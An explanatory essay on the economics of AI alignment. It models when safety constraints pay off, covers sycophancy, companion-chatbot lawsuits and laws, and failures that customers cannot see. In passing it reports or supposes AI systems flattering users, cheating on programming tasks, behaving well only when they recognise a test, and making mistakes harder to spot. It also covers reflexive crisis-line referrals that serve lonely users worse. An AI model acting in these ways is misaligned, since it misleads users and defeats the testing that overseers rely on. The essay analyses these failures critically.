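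The market corrected sycophancy when OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, but that was an extreme case, in which the flattery was obvious enough for users to post examples and laugh at them. Milder agreement is harder to notice. The participants in those experiments rewarded agreement even when the wording was machine-like, so a calm, neutral-sounding reply that takes the user's side could bring much of the commercial benefit without seeming like flattery. Companies may therefore have a commercial incentive to remove the sycophancy that users recognise and keep the rest.

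### When a constraint pays

A simple model shows how a company might weigh these pressures. Suppose a constraint makes a chatbot refuse more requests and reassures business customers. It costs the company a share *c* of its consumer revenue, *C*, and adds a share *b* to its business revenue, *B*. The change in revenue is

$$\Delta R = bB - cC$$

Suppose a company has consumer revenue of 100, and a constraint on its model reduces that revenue by 3% but raises business revenue by 10%. If business revenue is 60, the company loses 3 from consumers and gains 6 from businesses, a net gain of 3. If business revenue is 20, it loses 3 and gains 2, a net loss of 1. The constraint breaks even when business revenue is 30.

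If the constraint again raised business revenue by 10% and lowered consumer revenue by 3%, whether a company gained would depend on how much of its revenue came from businesses. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones. OpenAI got about 40% of its revenue from businesses at the start of 2026, or $67 for every $100 from consumers, so it would gain $3.70 per $100 of consumer revenue. Anthropic, at an estimated 80%, would have $400 from businesses for every $100 from consumers and would gain $37. A companion app with no business customers would lose $3. If the constraint raised business revenue by only 4%, a company would need $75 from businesses for every $100 from consumers to break even.

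In the model, the company must treat all its customers alike, but real companies often don't have to. A company could apply the constraint only to its business product, collect the gain of 2 or 6, and avoid the loss of 3. Business demand would then do nothing for consumers. Business demand protects consumers mainly when the improvement is in the AI model itself and is hard to switch off for one group. For example, consumers would probably benefit if a company trained its AI model to stop cheating on programming tasks, but not if it added a filter to its business service.

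Expected liability changes the result. Suppose that without the constraint there is a 4% chance each year of an accident that does harm worth 400, and that the constraint reduces the chance to 1%. It prevents expected harm of 12 a year, which is 3% of 400. The company takes this into account only to the extent that it would have to pay. If it expects to bear a share *s* of the harm through damages, fines and lost business, its net gain from the constraint is

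$$\text{gain} = bB - cC + 12s$$

| Business revenue | Gain from revenue alone | Gain if the company bears 10% of the harm | Gain if it bears 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | +3 | +4.2 | +9 |
| 20 | −1 | +0.2 | +5 |
| 0 | −3 | −1.8 | +3 |

A small amount of liability would change the decision of the company with business revenue of 20, but the companion app's maker adopts the constraint only if it expects to bear over 25% of the harm. If it expects to bear 10%, it rejects a constraint that costs it 3 and would prevent harm worth 12, because the other 90% of the harm falls on users, their families and other people.

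This comparison uses lost revenue as a rough measure of how much customers lose from the constraint. Some people may value the unrestricted chatbot at far more than they pay for it, and a full calculation would include their loss too. If the constraint stops harmless conversations as well as dangerous ones, it could do society more harm than it prevents.

Liability is also limited, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company worth 1,000 caused harm worth 10,000, it could pay for at most a tenth of the harm, however strict the law. For the catastrophes Aschenbrenner has in mind, the threat of a later lawsuit would be a poor substitute for rules that apply before release.

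### Lawsuits and rules on companion chatbots

Lawsuits and new laws in 2025 and 2026 increased the share of harm that makers of companion chatbots can expect to pay for. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this at that early stage and let most of the case continue, including claims that the app was a defective product. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others on undisclosed terms.

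The settlements probably cost the companies money, but because the terms are secret, other companies can't use them to estimate their own risk. The cases also ended without a final ruling on who is responsible for what a chatbot writes. A clear ruling for either side would have changed *s* for the whole industry.

Companies that make general assistants face similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, alleging that the company had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that the model was dangerously sycophantic. Even as allegations, these claims give companies a financial reason to worry about sycophancy, although users tend to rate sycophantic responses highly.

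New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to watch for signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services, and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million over a year. That could ruin a small companion app but is very little for a company the size of OpenAI.

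California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, has similar requirements, with extra protections for children, such as reminders to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If 10,000 people each won $1,000, the total would be $10 million, or about 12% of what all companion apps earned through the app stores in the first half of 2025. The law exempts chatbots used only for customer service, so it mainly affects products that sell a relationship.

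In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm and how they make money from users' engagement. The order imposed no penalty, but it required the companies to document how they had made decisions they might later have to defend.

Under this pressure, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and it did so by late November. These conversations were the app's main attraction, so the company gave up something its younger customers clearly wanted. It had said that minors were less than 10% of its users, which limited the business it could lose. A company with mostly teenage customers might have fought the lawsuits for longer.

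Legal pressure can also push a company towards replies that are easy to defend in court. If a law requires referrals to a crisis line, a company might add one to every conversation that mentions sadness, because only a missed referral could lead to a lawsuit. The chatbot would then follow the law and the developer's instructions but serve some users worse, such as a lonely person who wants to talk about a bad day and gets a crisis line number.

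The new rules also mostly cover behaviour that an inspector can check, such as whether a reminder appears every three hours. It is much harder to check whether a chatbot gives honest advice about a marriage. Companies also have a reason to oppose rules that would cost them more. OpenAI, for example, opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the most powerful models. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

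### Failures that customers cannot see

Economists call a product or service a "credence good" if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Car repair is a common example, because a driver whose car runs well may not know whether the garage replaced a part that didn't need replacing. Users can tell within minutes whether a chatbot is warm, and within weeks whether its tone changes. But it is hard for them to judge whether it would still behave well if it had more power or if nobody was checking, so that aspect of its quality is much closer to a credence good.

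Demand for a pleasant or predictable manner is therefore weak evidence of demand for less visible kinds of alignment. A warm chatbot can still give bad advice, and a consistent one can make the same hidden mistake every time. A business that insists on a fixed version will also keep that version's hidden faults. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would pass the tests a careful customer runs before buying it.

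Complaints can also mislead a company about its progress. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 bad answers a day and users notice 80 of them. The company then trains it to avoid the kinds of answer that people complain about, which removes 90% of the bad answers users would notice but only 10% of the others.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that users notice | 80 | 8 |
| Failures that users do not notice | 20 | 18 |
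| Total | 100 | 26 |
| Share that users do not notice | 20% | 69% |

The chatbot now has about a quarter as many failures as before. Complaints have fallen by 90%, but the hidden failures have hardly changed and now make up most of the total. The result could be worse if training taught the model to make its mistakes more convincing. Some of the 80 noticeable failures would then become hidden ones, and the company would see the same fall in complaints.

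The commercial value of fixing a fault depends on how likely someone is to discover it. Suppose a fault would cost a company $50 in lost business if customers found out, and fixing it would cost $10. If the chance of discovery is 80%, the company expects to lose $40 and should fix the fault. If the chance is 2%, it expects to lose only $1 and saves money by leaving the fault alone, even if the fault does just as much harm.

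Independent testing can change that calculation without changing what customers want. If a published test raised the chance of discovery from 2% to 30%, the expected loss would be 15, and the fix would be worth its cost. Gray Swan's comparison of cheating rates may have this effect, since buyers can now see a difference between models that would be hard to detect in finished work. Companies could respond by training their models to do well only on the test, much as Meta submitted a specially tuned model to Chatbot Arena. Testers would therefore need to keep some scenarios secret, replace them often and make sure they test the same model that customers get.
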